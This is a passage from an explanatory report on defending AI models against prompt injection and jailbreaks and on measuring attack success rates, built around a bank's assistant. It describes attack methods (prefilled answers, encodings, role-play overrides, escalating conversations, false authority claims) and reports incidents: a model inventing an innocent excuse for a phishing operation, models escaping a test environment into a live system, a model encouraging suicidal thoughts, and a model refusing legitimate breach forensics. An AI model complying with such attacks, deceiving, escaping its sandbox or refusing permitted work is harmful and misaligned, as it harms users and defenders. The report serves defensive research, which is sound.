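3. A second, quarantined model extracts the amount and account number. It can't call any tools.
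4. The software tags each value with its source and with who may read it. Before each tool call, it checks the tags against the bank's policies.

An instruction hidden in the invoice can't add a step, because the program is already written, but it could still make the quarantined model return the wrong account number. To guard against that, the bank's policy might require the customer to confirm any account number tagged as coming from a document, as this one is.

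#### The cost in completed tasks

Peters-Gill and colleagues measured how this protection affects task completion in systems where one agent delegates work to several others. On 112 professional tasks with no attacks, giving each agent its own CaMeL reduced the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. For the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the average loss was 13.4 points. Completion fell partly because the planning model has to write its program before it knows what the data looks like, even though the researchers had added descriptions of every tool's output to help. They ran CaMeL without any policies, so a bank that added payment rules might see a larger drop.

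On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, CaMeL reduced the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. Most of the reduction came from older models. GPT-4.1's rate fell from 36.1% to 0.5%, while none of the 949 attacks succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that the benchmark's attacks may be too weak for GPT-5.5.

The remaining successful attacks all had the same cause. One agent correctly treated a web page or database record as untrusted, then included its text in a request to another agent. The second agent's planning model treated the whole request as coming from its user. Keeping instructions and data in separate channels between agents stopped every attack in the test but lowered the task completion rate by another 3.2 points.

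#### What isolation gives up

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian object that isolation also blocks legitimate influence. If an email says that a department head has approved a refund, and it's true, an assistant should be able to act on it. A system that never lets outside text affect its actions would ignore the approval. CaMeL is less rigid because its program can include branches that depend on the data, but the planning model has to write those branches in advance.

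Limiting an assistant's actions also doesn't control what it says. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) tested another system of this type, which completed about as many AgentDojo tasks as CaMeL. In the one attack that the benchmark counted as successful, a user asked for a room at one hotel, and the attacker had planted a recommendation for another in the reviews. The agent booked the right hotel but quoted the reviews, including the planted recommendation. At the bank, a forged invoice that couldn't redirect a payment might still get the assistant to give out a fraudster's phone number as the supplier's helpline.

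## How jailbreaks get past refusal training

A prompt injection can work because nothing in the text shows whose instruction it is. That doesn't explain jailbreaks, where the instruction comes from the user and the harmful request is often stated openly. In several recent experiments, a model's internal activity distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones even when the model answered the harmful ones.

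### How developers train refusal

Developers start with a base model, which has learned to predict the next token from a vast amount of text and will continue almost any text. They then train it on example conversations, including refusals of harmful requests, and adjust it to favour answers that people or other models rate highly. This training makes refusals more likely after certain requests, but it doesn't delete what the model learned about forgery, for example. A bank employee who asks how to spot a forged payslip needs some of that knowledge.

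Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, showed that safety training can change mainly the first few tokens of a model's answers. The base version of Meta's Llama 2 gave harmful answers to 68.6% of 330 harmful instructions, but to only 2.1% when the researchers forced each answer to begin with a five-word apology, without any safety training. The chat version, which had received safety training, opened with one of two stock refusals 96.1% of the time, and its token probabilities differed from the base model's mainly at the start of an answer. When the researchers supplied the first few tokens of a harmful answer, the chat model's rate of harmful answers rose from near zero to over 50%.

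Qi and colleagues trace this to training. People seldom write training examples in which the model starts to help and then refuses. Training that rewards the model's own answers has a similar gap, because a model that nearly always opens with a refusal rarely gets corrected for what it would write after a different opening.

Training the chat model on 100 harmful examples raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9% in six updates. Six updates could hardly have taught it the knowledge needed to answer the 11 kinds of harmful request in the test, so it presumably had most of that knowledge already.

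### Conflicting goals and gaps in safety training

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt gave the best-known explanation of jailbreaks in *Jailbroken* (2023). They proposed two causes and used them to design attacks on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, which were then leading models.

"Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?" attributes some successful jailbreaks to competing objectives. Developers train a model to predict text, follow instructions and be safe, and a prompt can make the first two goals conflict with the third. In one test, GPT-4 was told to begin its answer with words that a refusal would be unlikely to follow. It gave a forbidden answer to 7 of 32 harmful requests, compared with 2 when the required opening was a neutral greeting. Rules against the usual wording of a refusal produced 8 forbidden answers, and reversing those rules produced none. The numbers are small, but the comparisons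 suggest that the content of the instructions mattered, not just their presence.

The other cause is mismatched generalisation, which means that safety training covers fewer kinds of input than the model can understand. When Wei and colleagues wrote the requests in an encoding that computers use to represent data as text, GPT-4 gave forbidden answers to 11 of the 32. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a less capable model, was less vulnerable to this attack because it mostly couldn't understand the encoded requests.

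Wei and colleagues therefore doubted that larger models would solve the problem. Conflicts between goals come from what developers train for, and safety training has to cover each new ability. They also argued that safeguards need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect. This is a problem for the bank, which has put a small, cheap validator in front of a large model. If the model can read an encoding and the validator can't, the validator can't recognise a harmful request written in it.

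The two causes remain a hypothesis, though widely accepted. Wei and colleagues couldn't look inside the commercial models, and *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still described the reasons for these failures as insufficiently understood. Later researchers have looked inside published models.

### How deep refusal goes in newer models

Refusal is still shallow in many newer models. In *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025), supplying the first 25 tokens of a harmful answer reduced refusal rates from nearly 100% to below 10% in several models. Claude Sonnet 4 was more resistant, but with 100 tokens supplied it refused less than 25% of the time.

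The harm was still detectable in the models' internal activity. Zhang and colleagues paused an answer partway through and inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn. This alone brought Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate back above 95%. In open models, a simple classifier applied to the internal activity at the inserted marker detected nearly all of the harmful answers, even thousands of tokens in.

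The bank's customers can't write the start of the assistant's answer, because that requires control of the model or its developer interface. *ShallowDefend* (2026) doesn't try to defend against attackers who have that control. But shallow refusal probably still matters to the bank, because a customer's prompt that gets the model to start helping has much the same effect as writing the start of its answer.

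Training can make refusal deeper. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes staged training that suppressed unsafe text between the 20th and 100th tokens 2.7 times as strongly as standard training did. The results depend on the model. *ShallowDefend*'s training added a lot of depth to a Llama model but little to Qwen3, and for both models the protection faded as the supplied text got longer.

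Strengthening a model's refusals can also make it refuse more harmless requests. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained three base models in three ways. The table shows their results for Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2.

| Training | Jailbreak prompts that worked | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 59.1% | 0.4% |
| Imitating example answers | 44.2% | 36.0% |
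| Imitating answers that first reason about safety | 38.6% | 0.8% |
| Learning to prefer good answers to bad ones | 3.4% | 31.6% |

Preference training let through the fewest jailbreaks on all three models, though about a fifth still worked on the Llama and Qwen models. It used a different selection of examples than the other methods did, which may explain some of its advantage.

### Role-play overrides

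A role-play override brings a model's refusal training into conflict with two other kinds of training. Models learn to follow harmless instructions, and an instruction to play a character is harmless in itself. They also learn from a great deal of fiction that characters behave consistently. If the character would never refuse, a refusal goes against both.

Wei and colleagues tested a popular persona prompt that worked on 31 of 32 requests with GPT-3.5 Turbo and 24 with GPT-4, but on none with Claude v1.3. Anthropic had apparently trained Claude to refuse harmful role-play. The training didn't protect it from other methods, and at least one attack succeeded on each of the 32 requests.

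In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) examined what role-play changes inside four open models. When they put harmful requests into four fictional or professional scenarios, average refusal rates fell from 41–99% to 0–10%. Part of the drop may be due to a difference in system messages, because three of the models received one with the plain requests but not with the role-play versions.

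The researchers also paired each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic and measured how strongly the model's internal activity distinguished the two. When role-play had overcome a refusal, the distinction kept 75% to 80% of its usual strength at the request, but only 9% to 14% where the answer begins. When the model refused despite the role-play, the distinction kept 26% to 30% of its strength where the answer begins. Editing the internal activity there could restore refusal, which suggests that the weakening helps cause the jailbreak.

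The persona was the least important part of these prompts. Adding one to a prompt that already had a scenario and task instructions raised harmful compliance by 12.4 percentage points on average, while adding task instructions to a scenario raised it by 53.7 points. This fits the idea of conflicting goals, since task instructions draw most directly on the model's training to do as the user asks.

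In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Zhong and Li (2026) shifted a small Llama model's internal activity towards a compliant persona without changing the prompt, and its refusal rate fell from 97.4% to 1.6%. Removing the persona component at a late stage of processing brought the rate back to 96.8%, while removing a random component at a nearby stage made no difference. More than half of the answers produced under the persona were incoherent or only partly harmful, so an attacker who gets past a refusal doesn't always get anything useful.

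### Three kinds of prompt chain

People use "recursive prompting" and "chained prompting" for three techniques that exploit different weaknesses.

**A fixed script** is a series of follow-up messages written in advance and sent in order, whatever the model replies. Its author can exploit safeguards that judge each request separately by dividing a forbidden task into parts that look harmless. Once someone has seen the script, it is the easiest kind of chain to defend against, because the messages don't change.

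In **an escalating conversation**, the attacker starts with an acceptable request and uses each reply as the basis for a slightly bolder one, as in the Crescendo attack that NIST describes. The model predicts its next answer from the whole conversation, including its own earlier answers, so having complied before probably makes it more likely to comply again. This resembles the experiments in which researchers supplied the start of a harmful answer, except that here the model wrote the earlier text itself.

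Long conversations can also weaken the character that developers train the model to play. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) found in *The Assistant Axis* that post-training only loosely holds a model to its role as a helpful assistant. Emotional disclosures and questions about the model's own nature tended to move it away from that role, while coding and how-to questions kept it there. This drift is therefore a less likely explanation for jailbreaks that escalate through a series of practical questions.

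In **an automated loop**, a program, usually another language model, revises the prompt after each refusal and tries again. Each attempt can begin in a new chat, so the target has no record of the earlier failures, while the attacking program keeps them all. The loop exploits the chance to try repeatedly and any clues in the refusals about what to change.

Zhang and colleagues' check on partly written answers reduced the average success rate of automated attacks, including two loops called PAIR and TAP, from over 50% to below 3%. A loop designed to get past the check itself might succeed more often.

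### Screening one message or the whole conversation

A customer might spread a request for help forging a payslip over ten innocent-looking questions, as in the multi-turn attack Crescendo. A validator that reads each question separately may find nothing to flag, and lowering its threshold would mostly make it flag more honest customers.

If the validator reads the whole conversation, it can detect that the ten answers together amount to a forgery guide, but this takes more computation. Rereading everything after each new message means processing 1 + 2 + … + n messages, or n(n + 1) ÷ 2, so a conversation with 20 customer messages requires 210 readings instead of 20. A detector limited to 512 tokens, such as PIGuard, would soon have to drop or split the earlier turns.

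A false positive can also do more harm, because the harmless sentence that triggered the validator stays in the conversation and may trigger it again at every later turn. The customer could then lose the whole chat instead of one message. The bank would have to measure the error rates again, since rates measured on single messages don't apply to conversations.

A screen can miss an attack even when it checks all the text. Jaiswal, Pratap and colleagues (2026) tested simple defences on ten small open models in *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks*, and long prompts with many steps of reasoning consistently got past the defences. Screening individual conversations also doesn't detect a task that someone divides among several chats or accounts. The bank would have to compare activity across sessions to detect that, or to detect an automated loop that starts afresh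 each time.

### What attackers' own logs contain

Most of this evidence comes from researchers' attacks. *Keep going, bro. You’ve got this!* (August 2026), by Cisco's security research group Talos, analyzes real attackers' prompts, using logs from computers running AI coding tools, including Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. The hackers had exposed the material online by accident, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026).

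Talos found that the attackers usually said they had permission. It found no sophisticated encoding or elaborate tricks. Claiming to own the target system was often enough, as was calling the work a bug bounty (a scheme in which companies pay people to report security flaws) or a hacking competition. One fraud operator wrote such a claim into the model's persistent memory, so every later session started with it. A validator that read only the operator's new messages would have missed the claim.

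In one case, a model objected to a bulk email operation and called it "phishing-adjacent". The operator then claimed the recipients were his own former users. The model accepted this without evidence, withdrew its objection, and made up an innocent explanation for file names that suggested otherwise.

The operators of a hacking toolkit called Hephaestus split the work among more than a dozen AI agents with narrow roles, so that no agent had the full plan, and described the tasks in neutral language. Talos found little or no sign that the models resisted.

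Several models required proof of authorisation before testing a company's systems. Another objected repeatedly to a man building a tool for flooding websites with traffic, but only after supplying the basic version. One attacker switched to an uncensored model after another model refused.

It's unclear from the logs how often such claims work, because Talos gives no overall success rate. The logs also come from people who carelessly left them exposed, and more careful attackers may use more elaborate methods. Still, they are good evidence that attackers often don't need elaborate methods, and a jailbreak test that used only elaborate prompts would miss the most common approach in these logs.

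### A novelist and a false claim of authority

A novelist might ask a general-purpose chatbot for a scene in which a forger makes a payslip. A tense scene with no usable method is not a jailbreak, but if the forger's dialogue amounts to working instructions, the fictional setting has led the model to provide something forbidden. A judge should count that as a failure even if the novelist was sincere, because the instructions would work equally well for someone who wasn't. The novelist still isn't an attacker, and closing her account would be a mistake.

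Making a model refuse more fiction would also affect harmless requests. Claude v1.3, which resisted every role-play attack in Wei and colleagues' tests, refused a harmless control request in the same format. When Chowdhury and colleagues edited two models' internal activity to counteract the effect of a fictional scenario, refusals of harmless requests rose by 33.5 percentage points in Llama and 87.4 points in Gemma.

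When a false claim of authority gets past a model, refusal training may or may not have failed. Developers may want a model to refuse some requests, such as those for help with a biological weapon, no matter who asks. If a claim of authority gets the model to comply with one of these, the training has failed. But developers generally want models to help people test the security of their own systems. If an attacker gets that help by falsely claiming to own a server, the model may have applied the right rule to false information.

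Falsely claiming permission counts as a jailbreak if the developer meant the model to refuse people without it. More refusal training won't solve this, because someone who does have permission could send exactly the same message. Refusing both can harm legitimate users. Cisco Talos' *the story behind the intelligence* reports that in July 2026 a model refused to analyse forensic data for the AI company Hugging Face during a breach, which delayed the company's response. It is better to check the claim outside the conversation. If someone tells a bank's assistant that he is a branch manager and needs a customer's balance, the bank can check which account he logged in with.

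### What a successful jailbreak shows about the model

A successful jailbreak shows that refusal training failed for at least one prompt, but not that the model has harmful aims. The harmful goal came from the user, and the model complied through the same tendency to follow instructions that produces its harmless answers. In Chowdhury and colleagues' experiments, the models had refused many of the same requests without the role-play. A model that wanted to cause harm wouldn't need a scenario and a list of task instructions before it helped. Even the model that invented an excuse for the bulk email operator may only have been making its answer fit a claim it had already accepted.

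A jailbreak doesn't rule out harmful aims either. Better evidence would come from what a model does when nobody asks it for anything harmful. In one of Lu and colleagues' simulated conversations, Llama 3.3 70B drifted from its assistant role and encouraged a distressed user's suicidal thoughts, although the user hadn't tried to jailbreak it. This serious failure may reflect an unstable character more than a lasting aim. Talos also mentions an incident that OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed, in which models escaped a test environment and broke into a live system to reach their objective. The testers had deliberately relaxed the safeguards, but the escape was the models' own way of pursuing the task, so it is more relevant to questions about aims than an answer that a user got through a jailbreak.

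## Attack success rate and how it is measured

One successful jailbreak proves that a model can fail, but the bank also wants to know how easily its assistant fails and whether the next version fails less often. Testers usually measure this with an attack success rate, which is the share of attacks, or of harmful goals, for which the attacker got the forbidden result.

### The parts of the rate

The attack success rate depends on the set of harmful goals, the set of attacks, the number of attempts allowed, the judge, and the rule for counting. Changing any of these can change the rate even if the model stays the same.

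Suppose the bank's testers pick 20 goals, such as getting instructions for forging a payslip, and make ten attempts at each. The judge marks 12 of the 200 transcripts as successes, spread across eight goals. The success rate is then 6% per attempt (12 of 200) and 40% per goal (8 of 20). The rate per attempt measures how often a single attempt succeeds, while the rate per goal measures the share of goals an attacker can reach in ten attempts. If the same 12 successes had fallen on only two goals, the rate per attempt would still be 6%, but the rate per goal would be 10%.

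Published attack success rates usually count goals rather than attacks, as *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) points out. An exception is the security company Gray Swan, which reports the chance that a single attempt breaks the model. In November 2026, its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* put that chance at 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon on requests for help with chemical weapons.

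The goals also have to be harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues reread 160 requests that an earlier study had written as violations of AI companies' policies. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests about political activities, they judged one a clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline and two harmless. If a test includes harmless requests, a model that answers them gets a higher attack success rate even though it has done nothing wrong.

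### Repeated attempts

If each attempt at a goal succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^K

Repeating an attack raises the chance that it succeeds at least once, even if the attack itself doesn't improve. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 10% after ten attempts, 63% after 100, and 98% after 392, the number of attempts one published attack used.

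Real attempts are rarely independent, and goals differ in difficulty. Two models could each fail on 1% of single attempts. If the first has a 1% chance of failing on each attempt, whatever the goal, 100 attempts at each goal would break about 63% of the goals. If the second always fails on one goal in a hundred and never on the rest, 100 attempts would still break only 1%. Putting an average rate such as Gray Swan's 1.4% into the formula therefore tends to overstate how many goals repeated attempts alone would break.

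Other factors can raise or lower the result. An attacker who learns from each refusal may have a better chance on the fiftieth attempt than on the first, but won't reach the fiftieth if the provider closes their account after the tenth. If the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, sending it 100 times is no more likely to succeed than sending it once.

How much a model's answers vary depends partly on temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model picks its next token. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 100 harmful requests to two Llama 2 models under 49 combinations of temperature and similar settings. The success rate for a single answer stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 answers rose with temperature. More randomness made some requests less likely to succeed, while it raised others from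 almost no chance of success to a small chance, which can be enough to produce a success in 49 tries.

Repeating a harmful request can get a model to comply even without a jailbreak. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 undisguised harmful requests to Llama 2 7B, and none succeeded on a single try. When they asked for 100 answers to each request, half of the requests succeeded at least once according to their strictest judge, and 42% did by a rough manual check.

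So a new attack that gets 50 tries needs a control in which the plain request also gets 50 tries. Chouldechova and colleagues ran such a control on Llama 2 7B at a high temperature, and plain requests reached a success rate of 83%. The best of 17 jailbreaks in the earlier study reached 88% on that model, but the five-point difference means little because the two studies used different judges. Most of the other jailbreaks scored below 60%.

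### How judges err

The simplest judge searches an answer for stock refusal phrases and counts any answer without one as a successful attack. Suppose a tester asks the bank's assistant how to forge a payslip, and it replies that a good forgery takes patience and the right software. The reply contains no refusal phrase, so this judge records a jailbreak, even though the answer wouldn't help anyone forge a payslip.

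Two benchmarks from 2024 tried to fix this. HarmBench came with a classifier trained to decide whether an answer is really an instance of the harmful behaviour requested. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) described a judge that scores how useful the answer is, and found that earlier automated judges had significantly overstated how well jailbreaks worked. Its judge, a language model, decides whether the answer is a refusal (r is 1 if so, otherwise 0), then rates from 1 to 5 how specific (s) and how convincing (c) it is:

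score = (1 − r) × (s + c − 2) ÷ 8

The cheerful payslip answer might get 1 for being specific and 2 for being convincing, which gives a score of 0.125 on a scale from 0 to 1. A complete and believable guide would score 1, and any refusal scores 0.

Nguyen and colleagues showed how much an attack's measured success rate still depends on the choice of judge. In one attack, they translated 50 requests into languages on which models have had little training, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, and sent them to three small models. A search for refusal phrases counted 144 successes in 150 cases (96.0%), a trained classifier counted 94 (62.7%), and a language model following the StrongREJECT criteria counted 4 (2.7%). The researchers read the 50 answers that the classifier's selection process had picked for one of the models and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

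For an attack that wraps requests in layers of fiction, the trained classifier counted no successes, while the StrongREJECT-style judge counted 56 of 150. The bank can't allow for this disagreement by treating one judge as simply stricter than the other.

#### Recent error rates

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judges with human labels. On 400 answers, including refusals, the best judge, JADES, agreed with people 92.3% of the time and wrongly counted 5.8% of failed attacks as successes. JADES breaks a harmful request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each. StrongREJECT agreed with people 89.5% of the time and HarmBench's classifier 88.3%.

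The second set had 330 answers and no refusals, and people had labelled 73 of the answers as successes. JADES again did best, with 95.2% accuracy. The judge from another benchmark, JailbreakBench, had 85.5% accuracy but only 64.7% precision. Those figures imply that it flagged about 85 answers, of which 30 were not jailbreaks, and missed 18 that were. Its success rate for the set would have been about 26%, quite close to the true 22%, because the false positives and missed jailbreaks partly cancelled out. A judge can therefore produce a nearly correct success rate while misjudging many individual answers. Each set of answers came from a team that had also designed one of the judges, so Mu gives more weight to results that hold on both sets.

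*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reported much worse results for automated judges. People labeled 6,642 answers that a StrongREJECT judge had flagged as harmful, and rated only 1,437 of them (22%) harmful. That percentage is based on the study's counts, because its text appears to swap the figures for harmful and harmless answers. On a balanced selection of these answers, four other judges did little better than guessing. The accuracy of HarmBench's classifier fell as low as 45% on one model's answers to plain requests.

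Those near-random results come from a hard subset of answers. The study left out every answer that the first judge had not flagged, which removed nearly all the easy refusals and kept the cases most likely to fool a judge. Its labellers also counted an answer as harmful if the model was trying to comply, even if the instructions wouldn't work, whereas StrongREJECT checks for useful content. Errors on flagged answers still matter most, because an attack success rate counts the answers a judge flags.

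Repeated attempts make a false success more likely. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, independently each time, then 100 harmless answers to a request give a 63% chance of at least one false success, by the same formula as before. One attack in the study, Best-of-N, sends up to 10,000 randomly altered versions of a request. In one comparison it had the highest measured success rate, but it ranked last after the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the judge's precision.

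Using several judges didn't solve the problem, because sometimes nearly all of them agreed on the wrong verdict. Collecting several flagged answers for each goal, instead of stopping at the first, helped more. The bank can do this with few resources, and a person can then read the answers.

### Whether jailbroken answers are any use

An attack can make the model's answers worse. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* found that rewriting prompts as jailbreaks significantly reduced a model's ability to respond to them. A 2025 study named this loss the jailbreak tax and found that it ranged from almost nothing to more than 90%, depending on the attack. A high attack success rate is less alarming when the tax is also high, because the attacker mostly gets poor answers.

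Jailbreaks reduce accuracy much less in newer and stronger models. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), all at Anthropic, applied 28 jailbreaks to harmless multiple-choice questions, mostly about biology, and compared the models' accuracy with and without them. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, lost an average of 33.1% of its normal accuracy, while Claude Opus 4.6, at maximum reasoning effort, lost 7.7%.

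The difference arises partly because 19 of the 28 jailbreaks hide the request in a cipher, which weaker models often can't decode. Losses were larger on tasks that need more reasoning, averaging 21.8% across the models on the benchmark that needed the most and 12.0% on the one that needed the least.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that a developer shouldn't count on jailbreaks to degrade a strong model's answers. The evidence supports this as a precaution, but it comes from one family of models and uses harmless questions in place of harmful ones. For each jailbreak, they reported the result from the best of ten ways of asking the question, reasonably assuming that an attacker would look for the best one. Jailbreaks may degrade performance more on long tasks. In a preliminary test where a version of Opus 4.6 worked as an agent, some of the jailbreaks reduced its performance by an average of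 40%.

The older finding was probably right about the models of its time. But a bank that tested its assistant on a small model and found the jailbroken answers useless would have to repeat the test after moving to a larger one. The usefulness of the answers is also different from the severity of the jailbreak. The Frontier Model Forum has proposed grading a jailbreak by what it enables, how widely it works and how easy it is to use (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy*).

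### The Resilience Gap

Some models give harmful answers even to plain requests, so a rate measured only under attack doesn't show how much the attack contributed. MLCommons, a consortium that develops benchmarks, measures both conditions on the same system:

Resilience Gap = share of safe answers to ordinary prompts − share of safe answers under attack

The ordinary prompts in this test are openly harmful requests with no jailbreak applied. Testers send these requests to the system, then send disguised versions of them, and the same judge scores both sets of answers. MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* describes the first version of the test, in which the share of safe answers under attack fell by an average of 19.81 percentage points across 39 text models, and 35 of the models received a lower safety grade.

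For the current version, *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) tested eight models with openly available weights on 264 requests, 24 for each of eleven kinds of harm, and counted the results of eleven attacks. Unsafe answers rose from 11.08% without attacks to 18.65% with them, a gap of 7.57 percentage points. The increases were largest for violent crime and weapons of mass harm, and role-play and ready-made templates were among the most effective attacks.

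The three smallest models had a mean gap of about 21 points, while the five larger ones averaged near zero. Three of the five had negative gaps, meaning that they gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it. These three models may be robust, may have failed to understand the disguised requests, or may have learned to refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak, harmless or not. Judge errors may also have affected the gaps, because Maple and colleagues found that judges tended to classify safe answers as unsafe.

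The fall from 19.81 to 7.57 points is not evidence of progress, because the two versions used different models, attacks and judging methods. A system with a small gap can also be unsafe. Suppose one assistant gives safe answers to 99% of plain requests and 90% of disguised ones, while another does so for 70% and 68%. The second has the smaller gap, but it gives more than three times as many unsafe answers under attack.

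The benchmark also uses known attacks, sends each as a single message, and doesn't revise the attack after a refusal. A small gap is therefore weak evidence about an attacker who adapts or who escalates over several turns.

### When two rates are comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing success rates. The rates have to estimate quantities worth comparing, and each has to measure its quantity accurately. The paper illustrates the first condition with a medical trial, which can't show that a new treatment is better by comparing its two-year survival rate with the old treatment's three-year rate.

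One jailbreak study reported that its attack succeeded on 89% of goals and an established rival on 31%. The new attack was scored on the best of 392 answers per goal, while the rival had only one answer per goal. Both figures may be accurate, but they don't show which attack is better.

Giving two attacks the same number of attempts makes the comparison fairer, but which one does better can depend on that number. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven attacks with equal limits on calls to the target model. With five calls per goal on Llama 3.1 8B, the automated loop TAP had a success rate of 60.5%, compared with 43.5% for Best-of-N. With 100 calls, Best-of-N did better, at 96.0% compared with 91.5%. A curve of success rate against number of attempts shows this reversal, which can't be seen from a single rate.

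The second condition can fail even when two tests use the same judge. If the judge detects a share d of real successes and wrongly counts a share f of failures, then for single attempts with a true success rate a, the measured rate will on average be:

measured rate = d × a + f × (1 − a)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that attacks break half the time. The judge scores about 80% of each system's answers correctly, yet it reports an attack success rate of 46% for the first and 60% for the second. These figures imply that the judge detects 76% of successful attacks on the first system and counts 16% of failed attacks as successes, compared with 90% and 30% on the second. A bank choosing between them might pay more for the first system even though it is no safer.

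If the bank knows both error rates for a system, it can recover the true rate:

a = (measured rate − f) ÷ (d − f)

For the second system, this gives (0.60 − 0.30) ÷ (0.90 − 0.30), or 50%. To estimate d and f, people have to label some of the answers that the judge passed as well as some that it flagged. The correction in *A Coin Flip for Safety* used only flagged answers, so it could remove false successes but couldn't add real successes that the judge had missed. The bank would need separate estimates of d and f for each system. If it wants to compare attacks, it would also need separate estimates for each kind of attack, because some attacks produce strange answers that judges misread more often.

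Suppose two suppliers each offer a bank an assistant, one advertising a 3% attack success rate and the other 12%. The bank can't tell which assistant is safer unless both suppliers used the same goals, attacks, number of attempts and rule for counting successes, and someone checked the judge's errors on both assistants. It would do better to run one test on both.

### Counting what the attacker spends

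A success rate measured over a fixed number of attempts also doesn't show how soon the attack worked. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) compares a model that complies on the first attempt with one that refuses nine times and complies on the tenth. If ten attempts are allowed, the attack success rate is 100% for both, though the second model took ten times as much effort to break.

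Some researchers measure the effort of an attack in floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. Processing text takes roughly 2 × N × L operations, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and L is the length of the text in tokens. They add up the operations used by the target model, the judge and any model that writes the attacks to get the total computation for each attempt. They then plot the share of attack goals achieved against the average computation used, and find how much computation it takes to achieve half of the goals.

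The table shows results for the smallest and largest of three Qwen2.5 models, with up to ten steps per goal. Computation is in trillions of operations.

| Attack | Success rate, 0.5 billion parameters | Success rate, 7 billion | Computation to break half the goals, 0.5 billion | Computation to break half the goals, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised string of characters | 99% | 73% | 20.0 | 399.7 |
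| Another model rewrites the prompt | 99% | 97% | 15.5 | 38.9 |
| Ready-made templates | 99% | 94% | 8.2 | 22.8 |

On the larger model, optimised strings cost about 17 times as much as templates and worked less often, so a sensible attacker would start with templates. A defence that stopped only optimised strings would barely hinder attackers.

The measure also showed a weakness that appeared during training. Tulu 3 is an open model whose developers published its intermediate versions. Attacks using templates took 52.4 trillion operations to break the version that had learned to imitate example answers, but 25.7 trillion to break the final version, which had gone through two more stages of training.

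Part of the apparent protection from size comes from measuring attacks by the compute they use. The 7-billion-parameter model is about 14 times the size of the smallest one, so each step of the string attack takes roughly 14 times as much compute. That accounts for most of the twentyfold rise in the table; the number of steps rose by much less.

He and colleagues have other objections to counting operations. Nobody outside the developer knows how many operations a closed commercial model uses. A single total also treats a call to the target like computation on the attacker's own machine, although only the call risks a rate limit or a closed account. They instead count calls to the target and calls to the attacking model separately. One attack in their comparison succeeded on 98.7% of goals with an average of 3.9 calls to the target, but it needed many calls to the attacking model to prepare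 them.

Calls to the target are probably the more useful count for the bank's security staff, since they appear in the bank's logs and the bank can limit them. Its managers may prefer a measure in money, such as FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which estimates what an attacker would expect to spend before finding a universal jailbreak. Ehghaghi and colleagues argue that a defender only needs to make attacks cost more than they are worth. By that standard, an assistant that costs $50 to jailbreak might be safe enough if the attack yields an embarrassing screenshot, but not if it yields a forged payslip that can secure a loan.

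## What it shows when an attack fails

Testers can work out how much effort a jailbreak takes only once one has worked. Suppose the bank's testers spend a week trying to get the assistant to explain how to forge a payslip, and nothing works. Whether the bank can conclude that its assistant is safe, or at least hard to break, depends on what the testers tried and how that compares with what a real attacker would try.

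### One success and a thousand failures

One successful attack shows that the system has a weakness, even if every later attack on the same version fails. The tester can conclude this without knowing why the prompt worked or how rare such prompts are.

A weakness exposed by a jailbreak may still be minor. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* discusses a reported technique that got Claude Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. When Anthropic tried the same tasks on less capable models, many identified the same vulnerabilities, and all of them, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic has an obvious interest in calling the behaviour a borderline case for its safeguards, as it did, but the comparison is a fair check, because a jailbreak adds little danger if it extracts only what other models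 already provide.

People can also disagree about whether an attack succeeded. SecurityWeek reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have gotten useful information on explosives and other sensitive subjects from Fable 5, and posted screenshots as support. Anthropic replied that this was not a jailbreak of its safety systems, because a true jailbreak would have to bypass its core safeguards and give meaningful help with something like developing bioweapons. The bank can avoid most disputes of this kind by settling its list of forbidden results before testing starts.

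A failure has many more possible explanations than a success. There may be no prompt that works, or the testers may not have thought of it, given up too soon, or been unlucky in the model's random choice of words. The judge may also have missed a success. The record of the test can look the same in all these cases, so the bank needs a reason to think that other attacks would fail too before it concludes anything beyond the attempts themselves.

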